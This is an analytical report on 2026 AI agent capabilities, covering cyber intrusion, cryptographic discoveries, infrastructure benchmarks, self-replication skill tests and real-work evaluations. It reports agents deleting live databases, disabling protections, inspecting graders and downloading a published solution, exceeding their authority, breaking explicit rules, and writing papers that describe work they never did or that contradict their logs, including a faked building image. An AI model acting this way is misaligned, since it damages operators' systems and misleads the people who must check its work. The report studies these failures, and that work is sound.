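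Irregular's conclusion was reasonable at the time but no longer describes the best systems. Irregular wrote it after the espionage campaign, which it describes well, but before Mythos Preview completed AISI's range and before the incidents of 2026. To get through the range's 32 steps, the model must have kept a usable plan and recovered from at least some dead ends. The Hugging Face incident also makes it hard to maintain that every real intrusion needs a person to direct it.

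Part of the argument still holds. Mythos Preview failed four of ten attempts even in its better test, and a network with no defenders is the easiest kind to plan an attack on. Irregular observed that longer chains of steps were effective at stopping models, and breaking into a large, closely monitored company would take more than 32 steps. No public result shows a model breaking into such companies at a known rate. Irregular was cautious about assuming that the weaknesses it found in models would last, and it built the CyScenarioBench benchmark partly to track them.

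Irregular also asked why, if models are so capable, there had been no wave of fully automated attacks. It answered that solving a well-defined puzzle is very different from working in an uncertain environment. In July 2026, CyberScoop mentioned a recent report which found that the threat level across the internet had not materially changed, even though AI was uncovering a large number of flaws. By December, Wall Street Journal reporters were calling 2026 a year of unprecedented cyberattacks, in an article carried by Hindustan Times. Neither account measures how many attacks used AI. A lack of attacks could mean that models are less capable than tests suggest, or that defenders had the best models first and fixed flaws quickly, while a rise in attacks could have causes unrelated to AI.

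### The cryptographic discoveries

Cryptography keeps data private as it travels between machines, and digital signatures prove that a software update comes from its maker. A weakness in the mathematics behind them could let an attacker read the data or forge the signature without breaking into a server. Official statements from early December 2026 connect AI with discoveries of this kind, and press coverage has sometimes confused these discoveries with work that Anthropic had already published.

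Published work gives the clearest view of what a model contributed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break some of today's cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and the attack put no production system at risk. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other attack applies to a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers study versions with fewer rounds because they are easier to attack, and the full version remains unbroken.

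Anthropic said that Mythos Preview largely conducted this research itself, while people supplied direction, computing resources and extensive verification (The Hacker News, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, based on findings from an internal Claude research model. They include a theoretical method for using a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Twenty-one independent cryptographers said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the sizes used in practice, it would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical.

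Two days later, the NSA, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, issued a joint warning with two other US agencies. The agencies said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They credited frontier models with solving previously unsolved mathematical problems and said this ability had implications for cryptography. They did not name an algorithm, a company or a model, or say that a model had made the discoveries. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

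OpenAI and Anthropic gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They don't affect the new US standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods.

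The companies credit the discovery of the weaknesses to researchers who were testing models. Their statements don't establish that AI has broken the internet's encryption, or even that a model found the weaknesses by itself. The models probably contributed a good deal, since both companies are adding safeguards to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But the companies don't say how the researchers and models divided the work, and the July account of Mythos Preview can't answer that, because it concerns different models and different mathematics.

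It is also uncertain how serious the weaknesses are. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA's own release described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat". This is compatible with the calmer joint statement, because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and wait for a way to read it. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators of sensitive systems to remove several common encryption methods but doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them. The NSA even allows larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

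The companies' actions may be better evidence of how serious the weaknesses are than the adjectives used to describe them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems done earlier. The government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031. The companies know what they found, and replacing cryptography that quickly is expensive, so they presumably consider the weaknesses serious, though that doesn't mean anyone can use them against a server today.

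## Setting up and running infrastructure

Infrastructure is everything needed to run a program where other people can use it, such as computers, accounts, supporting software and network connections. A tester can easily check whether a new website loads, but checking whether it is set up well is harder, because a site that loads today may be insecure or expensive to run, or may stop working after a restart.

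### The stages of the work

Setting up infrastructure starts with getting machines, usually by opening an account with a cloud company and renting them. The next steps are to install software versions that work together and to configure the network and permissions so that only the right programs and people can reach the service. Deploying means putting the program on the machines and opening it to users. After that, someone has to watch for errors, slowness and rising costs, and repair what breaks.

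An agent is autonomous at a stage if it chooses and carries out the actions itself. It still acts with someone else's identity, money and permission, so a claim that an agent set up a server "by itself" should state what a person approved beforehand.

| Stage | What an agent can do itself | Where it may need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining machines and accounts | Choose a provider, open an account, rent a machine | Proving identity, accepting terms, supplying a payment method |
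| Installing software | Work out what the program needs and resolve conflicts | Providing licences and private passwords |
| Configuring networks and permissions | Connect the parts and write access rules | Deciding who should have access |
| Deploying | Build, upload and start the program | Approving the release, if the company requires it |
| Watching | Read logs and alerts | Deciding how much failure and cost is acceptable |
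| Repairing | Find the fault, then restart, reverse or change something | Approving steps that could destroy data |

### What agents can open and buy in 2026

Most agents used to get stuck when they had to open an account or pay for a service, but two companies have removed much of that obstacle for their own customers. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and protects them from attack, announced a system it designed with the payment company Stripe. An agent can use it to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and obtain an API token, a secret code that lets software control the account.

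The person signs in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity, and must accept Cloudflare's terms. If Stripe has no payment method on file, the agent asks for one. The agent never receives the card number, and by default Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider.

*Cloudflare lässt die KI-Agenten los*, an article in IT-Administrator, warns that someone who runs several agents could still lose control of the costs despite that limit, and that the system leaves largely open who is liable when an agent publishes faulty software. The limit also applies to each provider separately, so an agent with accounts at six providers could spend up to $600 a month.

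Other companies are working on payments for single requests. AI Central's *Payment Required* describes x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price. The agent, which needs no account with the seller, signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with proof of payment.

Amazon's cloud business already offered x402 to all its customers in August, but Cloudflare's version was still in a closed beta for eligible American buyers and sellers at the end of September, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*. Cloudflare has also announced wallets in which a person controls the main account and the agent gets a smaller one with a fixed amount to spend. 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026) reported that when the wallets launched in August, users could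 reserve a name but not deposit money. Some reports that agents can now spend money by themselves therefore described products that few people could use.

Tools that let agents move money were spreading before these launches. AISI classified more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked.

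### Putting a small web service online

Suppose a tennis club wants a page where members can book courts. An agent has written the program and tested it on the club secretary's laptop, and she asks it to put the page online through Cloudflare and Stripe. She signs in to Stripe. The agent looks through the catalogue of services, chooses hosting and a database, and stops to ask her for a payment card. Cloudflare finds no account under her email address, so it opens one and returns an API token. The agent registers a domain name and uploads the program.

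The upload fails because the program needs a library that the laptop had and the hosting service lacks. The agent adds it to the list of requirements and tries again. The page now loads, but booking a court produces an error. The log shows that the program is still trying to connect to the database on the laptop, so the agent enters the new address. The next booking also fails because the new database has no tables, so the agent runs the script that creates them.

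Finally, the domain name doesn't work yet, because a new name takes time to spread across the internet. The agent should wait. If it mistakes the delay for a fault, it might change settings that were correct.

To check its work, the agent opens the page at its public address, books a court, reads the booking back and cancels it. This is a much better check than seeing whether the page loads, because the page loaded even before the database worked. But the service could still have serious faults that this check misses.

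| Fault | Why the check misses it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read members' phone numbers | Bookings also work when permissions are too broad | Trying to read the data without signing in |
| There are no backups | Nothing has gone wrong yet | Restoring the database from a backup |
| A setting will disappear at the next restart | The program hasn't restarted | Restarting it and booking again |
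| Each open page contacts the database every second | One short visit costs almost nothing | Estimating the bill for a normal month |

Open permissions are a particular risk because they often make an error message go away. If the program can't read the database, giving everyone access lets it pass the booking test.

The running cost is also easy to miss. If 50 members leave the page open all day, it sends about 130 million requests a month. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million, the club would pay $65 a month for a page that should cost almost nothing. Stripe's limit wouldn't stop the charge, because it is set at $100.

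### From set-up benchmarks to Terminal-Bench

In early 2025, agents often failed at installing software. *EnvBench* (2025) tested whether agents and a simpler method could prepare 994 software projects for use. The best results were 22 of 329 Python projects (6.7%) and 196 of 665 projects in Java and related languages (29.5%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the testers analysed the Python code for problems but compiled the other projects. Neither check ran the finished program, so both figures may include projects that wouldn't have worked.

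*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) attributes this weakness to long chains of decisions and dependence on outside tools. For example, a project may need an old library that works only with an old version of Python, and that version may not install on a new operating system. The agent may not discover a bad early choice until many steps later.

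Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam also built a benchmark for this stage, SetupBench, in 2025. *DeployBench* (2026), which cites SetupBench, tests agents on deploying the software that accompanies research.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas including software, operations, security and science, so only part of the score reflects infrastructure skills. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. With three attempts per task, these scores correspond to 133, 129 and 127 successes in 198 runs. On Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. These results are too close to show which model is best.

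The version of the test affects scores far more than these differences do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8% on version 2.1, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, but only 34.4% on the harder version 3.0, where it had the best result at launch. The harnesses also differed, but the new tasks probably explain most of the drop. Version 4.0 removed tasks that had become too easy, repaired 19 others and changed the computing resources available to agents. Its developers say these changes require new runs. The rise in the best score from 34% on version 3.0 to 67% on version 4.0 therefore reflects both better models and a different test.

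Testers can also report different scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra's Terminal-Bench score in Anthropic's table differs from the one in Artificial Analysis' own run. Different test settings could explain this without a mistake on either side. Scores may also differ between benchmark versions, since version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but scores them with updated tests. A comparison of two models should therefore use scores from the same tester and the same version.

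### Diagnosing and repairing a running service

A command-line task usually ends when the agent stops, but a running service continues to receive visitors, and a repair can fail later or break something else. IBM's ITBench benchmark covers this kind of work. Its scenarios involve keeping services running, security and compliance, and financial operations, according to *The Last Human Gate* (2026).

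*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) explains that ITBench treats a failure as repaired when the alert stops. An agent might stop the alert by cutting off the visitors who were triggering it. In Artificial Analysis' version, ITBench-AA, an agent examines a saved record of a failure and names the components responsible, so the test measures diagnosis but not whether the agent could carry out the repair.

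Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed failures still received an invalid repair. Their own benchmark tests repairs through 20 tasks in three realistic applications, including a workplace chat service with 45 component services. The agent has an hour for each task. The service must then work properly for three minutes under fresh traffic, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The agent also fails if it damages protected data or changes anything outside the permitted area. The best system passed 64.3% of the time. That could slightly understate its ability, because models' security filters sometimes blocked the work, and a task counted as failed if it was still blocked after three retries.

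*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks, such as restoring a database or recovering a crashed machine. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a perfect result in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%). Its average score with partial credit was 89.2%, which overstates how dependable it was.

Gao and colleagues also grouped the checks by what they tested. Together, the systems passed 91.5% of checks on whether the repaired service worked and 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last. They passed only 38.9% of clean-up checks, but these came from just two tasks. One task recreated an incident at a university computing centre in which a rebuilt machine no longer matched its entry in a registry. The agents often got data flowing again, but in 53 of 54 checks they left the incident marked as open, so another engineer might waste time on a problem that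 no longer exists.

These tests all tell the agent that there is something to fix. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, removed that help. Their agents woke every two minutes, read a growing list of alerts and had to work out what was wrong. Over an hour, about 60 faults appeared, and around six were active at a time. For each fault, an agent could earn a third of the credit for grouping its alerts correctly, another third for also finding the cause, and the rest for also repairing it. If a, b and c are each 1 for success and 0 for failure at those three steps, the score for a fault is:

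(a + ab + abc) / 3

An agent that recognised every fault but never found a cause would score 33 out of 100. The best agent scored 41.3, and a simple rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. No method in the main comparison repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

| Test | The agent's job | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, as cited by Tian and colleagues | Repair one fault at a time | 78.5% |
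| InfraBench | Complete one repair or set-up task perfectly | 77.8% |
| Incident-Arena | Repair one fault safely and lastingly | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Notice and repair many overlapping faults | 2.4% |

Tian and colleagues got the 2.4% using two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 on each run, so the figure doesn't measure what the best systems can do. Each fault also ended by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, so a correct repair could come too late. In one case, Claude Code found the affected service but tried two useless changes and a forbidden one before reversing the faulty update, two minutes before the fault ended. The agents may have been slow rather than incapable, but a slow repair still leaves visitors with a broken website in the meantime.

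### Repairs that do damage

The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can interfere with live systems nobody asked them to touch. Agents can also damage the systems they are supposed to look after. In SRE-Marathon, one method running on Kimi K2.5 made the service's problems about 50% worse for visitors than doing nothing. The same method running on GPT-5.6 Luna slightly reduced the problems.

InfraBench's logs show agents taking more drastic steps, such as deleting live copies of a database and wiping a machine to make it rejoin a network. One agent turned off a whole layer of protection on seven machines to get past a single faulty security rule. Thirteen of the 18 systems had at least one attempt in which opening a damaged database could destroy the records needed to recover it, a risk a careful engineer would have avoided by copying the files first.

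Reviewers flagged only 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. Most of those were attempts to look at the grading program, including one in which an agent downloaded the published solution. The low share is not very reassuring, because a single command can delete a database and unflagged commands weren't necessarily safe.

Agents are more likely to exceed their authority when their instructions are vague. Fu and colleagues cite research in which coding agents with incomplete instructions for infrastructure work did so in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. That gap may not hold for the newest models, but it is a good reason to start an agent on a copy of the database and to deny it permission to delete backups.

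### The skills needed for self-replication

A system that copied itself to other computers would need many of the same skills. AISI tests these skills separately with simplified tasks, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying time on a cloud computer. As mentioned earlier, success on 11 of these tests rose from under 5% to over 60%, a level two models had reached by summer 2025.

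The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. AISI considered real-world success unlikely at the time, because a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, a system would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if nobody were watching.

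The results are over a year old, and newer models might well do better. But the Cloudflare and Stripe system does little to remove the identity obstacle for an agent acting without permission, because a person must first sign in and agree to pay.

### Why this ability multiplies the others

An agent needs a working environment, where it can run the program, to finish a programming job. Suppose that in such an environment it can build a feature that is a day's work 72% of the time, the rough estimate given earlier for GPT-6 Astra on fully specified, checkable tasks. If it could prepare the environment only 7% of the time, about the best EnvBench result for Python, it would finish about 5% of jobs that start without one. With the same programming ability, it would finish about 65% if it could prepare the environment 90% of the time.

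Longer tasks usually need more than one environment. An agent working on a project for a week may need a database on Monday, a test copy of the website on Wednesday and a faster computer on Thursday. If it has to ask a person each time, it may spend hours waiting, and a request made late on Friday could go unanswered until Monday. An agent that can set these up itself, within an agreed budget, can keep working.

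An AI system that can set up infrastructure can also check more of its own work. It can put a trial version of a website online, send it thousands of simulated visitors and fix what breaks before customers use the site. In security work, it can build a copy of a program and confirm that a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. It can rent ten machines, try ten solutions at once and keep one that passes the tests.

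How much this helps depends on the kind of infrastructure work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing serving software, so an agent that can monitor a system well may still be unable to build one. A larger budget also lets a mistaken agent do more before anyone notices. If it rents ten machines at $2 an hour each on Friday evening and leaves them running, it will have spent $1,200 by Monday morning, 60 hours later.

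## How test results compare with real work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work that its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

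### Epoch's trial on its own work

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to find the context they needed and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it applies to its employees' work, and a score of 100% meant it would be fine to automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

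Hong and colleagues count a score of about two thirds as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier requirements. For example, they were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about what those models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake, but a careful one would check the empty runs before writing about them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. The models were generally better at coding and data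 analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples.

Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample of office work, and 100% is a strict standard, since people's first drafts often need changes too. Epoch also removed a task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, it could keep reporting that no model meets its standard while models take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then be the better measure of progress.

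### Other tests modelled on whole jobs

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a test called GDPx on 2 November. It puts models into simulated workplaces in eleven fields, including chip design, security, biology, law and finance, with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12% of the tasks and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would.

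SemiAnalysis designed GDPx partly in response to GDPval, the OpenAI test on which GPT-5.5 beat or tied human experts 84.9% of the time. SemiAnalysis fairly objects that GDPval gives the model all the context it needs, but GDPx has its own slant. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most capable AI to earn money soonest, so the 12% score is weak evidence about routine office work. GDPx also counts every field equally, so a model that scored zero in finance and law could still reach 12% overall by averaging almost 15% in the other nine. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in security, biology and alignment, so those scores partly reflect refusals rather than lack of ability.

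Three tests from the summer of 2026 also found low success rates. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks based on projects lasting several weeks, with the facts scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

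The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects it attempted. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four assignments in a test that UC Berkeley researchers built from assignments supplied by working professionals.

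| Test | Date of result (2026) | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | April | An expert finds the work as good as a professional's, or better | 84.9% |
| UC Berkeley's test | July | The agent completes the assignment | About 25% |
| Remote Labor Index | July | A client would accept the work as equal to a professional's | 16.1% |
| GDPx | November | The work passes on a single attempt | 12% |
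| AA-Briefcase | June | The work meets every criterion | 3% |

All five benchmarks use work that professionals do or might do. Their results range from 3% to 85% because they differ in how much of the context they supply, how strict the scoring is, and which jobs the designers picked. A tendency of benchmarks to overstate what AI can do can't explain the range, since all five are benchmarks. Judges for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index answer nearly the same question, but the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require specialised software, such as 3D modelling programs, which agents use badly.

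Low scores also go out of date quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the test launched, and about eight months later Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so neither the 16.1% nor the 3% on AA-Briefcase describes the best systems of December.

### Succeeding every time

ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks, measures reliability by repeating each task three times under identical conditions. The best model completed fewer than half of the tasks all three times.

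This result is less bad than it sounds. If a system had a 79% chance of success on every task and its failures were random, it would succeed three times in a row on about 49% of them. A system that always solved just under half of the tasks and never solved the rest would have the same rate of three successes in a row.

The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, which tests whether a model can find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports, so its average on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and about 91%. An analyst who asked each question once would probably be pleased with it, but someone who used it to produce a monthly report would eventually get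 a wrong figure, and would want to know which questions it tends to get wrong.

### OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks their employees need done. In November OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, as the infrastructure figures given earlier show. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

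Nobody outside OpenAI can check these records, but they make its products look worse than its benchmark scores do, which is some reason to believe them. They also avoid a common weakness of tests, because no designer had to guess what real work is like. But employees decide what to hand to an agent, and most probably don't give it tasks they consider hopeless.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. For newer models, Naam uses the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with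 every five points on ECI. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the internal figures.

The same system can succeed on a third of half-day tasks and still reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, if each rate is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The close match with Naam's number is partly luck, because his includes an adjustment and this curve extends far below the shortest task used to draw it. But much of the reason his number is so low is that it requires 80% success rather than 50%. An agent with this record could save a researcher a good deal of time on two-hour jobs, if somebody checks its work.

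### How much of the gap is real

METR's task times may not be directly comparable with OpenAI's. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam concedes that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect such experts, their 16 and nine minutes could correspond to as much as 160 and 90 minutes on METR's scale, which would leave gaps of about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. But ten is the top of the estimated range. If experts are only three times as fast, gaps of 11-fold and 14-fold remain.

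The error that ErnestScribbler estimated in METR's human times could explain part of the remaining gap. The higher figures in Naam's comparison are also estimates, based on an index of benchmark scores. If we use METR's actual result for Mythos Preview instead, the gap for OpenAI is 15-fold before any correction for expert speed, although OpenAI's later models should do better than Mythos Preview.

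Real requests are often unclear or impossible, which lowers a system's 80% horizon far more than its 50% horizon. If one request in ten can't be carried out as written, a system has to succeed on 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With the curve above, that cuts the 80% horizon by about two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than 30%, compared with what they would be if every request were clear. If 15% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall by about seven-eighths. If more than 20% were, no system could have an 80% horizon.

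Naam tried to allow for this by adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which is why his figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's. The adjustment is a matter of judgment, and small changes in the assumed share of bad requests would change the result a lot. It also isn't obvious that someone deciding whether to use an agent should want the adjustment. A good colleague would ask what an unclear request means, and an agent that guesses instead has failed at part of the job, even if nobody could have done the task as worded.

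Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. That could mean progress on benchmarks carries over poorly to real tasks. But people tend to give a better agent harder and vaguer work, so a flat success rate could hide an improvement. Giving an old model and a new one the same real requests would help separate these explanations.

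Naam's practical point holds despite these objections. A manager who reads that a model has an 80% horizon of several hours and hands it an afternoon's work without checking will get unsatisfactory results much more often than one time in five. The claim of a 33-fold gap is weaker, because expert speed and unclear requests could account for most of the gap. The data also covers only two companies. Anthropic has not published anything as detailed, which Naam complains about.

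### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks in METR's November update. These tasks matter because AI research depends on open-ended work. Models designed new AI evaluations and scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people at the scoring.

Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements seem to conflict, but the account doesn't define the bar. Both would be true if the bar is the minimum for competent work and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. In that case, the models went from clearly inadequate to barely adequate in a year but still produced nothing METR wanted. If the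 bar measured usefulness, one of the statements must be wrong.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The scores depend on a few people's opinions, and those people may raise their expectations as the models improve.

Another test involved whole research projects. Researchers at Princeton and their colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days to work, and thousands of dollars of computing and API credit. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the papers' original authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

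The agents proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Their own automatic reviews contained many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents finished hours before the deadline with more than half of their API budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length.

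The reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The test also covered only two projects. But the unspent budget and the broken rules don't depend on the reviewers' preferences, and the pattern resembles what Epoch found, with the AI making good suggestions but then deciding poorly which to pursue and how.

### Why results shrink outside the test

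Unclear goals explain much of the difference between test results and real work. A benchmark with automatic scoring needs a result that a program can check, so its designers have already decided most of what counts as good. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR lists this among the systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A request at work may be a sentence long, and the person who wrote it may not know what they want until they see a draft. METR's original tasks also involved no other agents to coordinate or compete with, whereas a real project can depend on a colleague who is on holiday or a client who changes the brief halfway through.

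Even when the goal is clear, overlooking one file can spoil a whole memo. Such errors also become harder to notice as models improve. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models missed relevant files or delivered unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but left out details that could be found only by combining several sources, according to The Decoder. A manager who hasn't read the sources can't tell that these details are missing.

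Errors also build up over a long job. Microsoft researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on complex document work and found that they corrupted an average of 25% of the content, as Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something* reports. Corrupting 3% of the intact text in each of ten rounds of editing would do that much damage, even though no single edit would look alarming. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

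METR's tasks seldom penalize mistakes or require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, according to the list that Witkin quotes. At work, an email to the wrong client can't be taken back. This is one reason an agent may do well on a test where it can try something, see an error message and try again, but do poorly in a job where a failed attempt does harm.

People then have to check the results, and an agent's own account of its work may be unreliable. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine systems worked on 15 open scientific problems. None of the 135 papers they wrote met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a research integrity check, usually because the paper described work the system had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs, and in 21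 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers that passed the integrity check. But it was also the judge, and a model may be lenient towards work that resembles its own. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time. So the ranking of the systems is doubtful. The high failure rate is more convincing, because the other systems' logs show what they did, and leniency would have lowered the rate.

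The same problem arises outside science when one model checks another's work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its actual 3D model was faulty. The Decoder explains that a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, which agents are bad at doing. The AI judges ranked the systems in the right order, so they may still be useful for comparing them.

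### When an unreliable agent still saves time

Whether an agent is worth using depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person does the task from scratch whenever it fails. If checking takes one hour, the person spends an average of about 3.2 hours per task (one hour plus 54% of four hours), which saves about a fifth of the time. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to almost 4.2 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

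More generally, if the task takes a person T hours, the check takes c hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, using the agent saves time only when

c < pT

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, using it saves time only if checking its work takes less than 46% of the time the task would have taken without it. Code with a good set of tests easily meets that condition. A legal memo may not, because checking it properly can mean reading most of the same documents. The formula leaves out the agent's fee and assumes that the check catches every failure. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too pessimistic if a draft that meets 65% of the requirements needs only an hour of repairs.

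AI systems that fail many realistic tasks can still speed people up. In a pilot study that METR published on 30 November, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was a pilot, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. People in the study could steer, correct and discard what the model produced, which helps to explain why it could be useful despite such failures. In most of the tests above, the agents had to do this for themselves.

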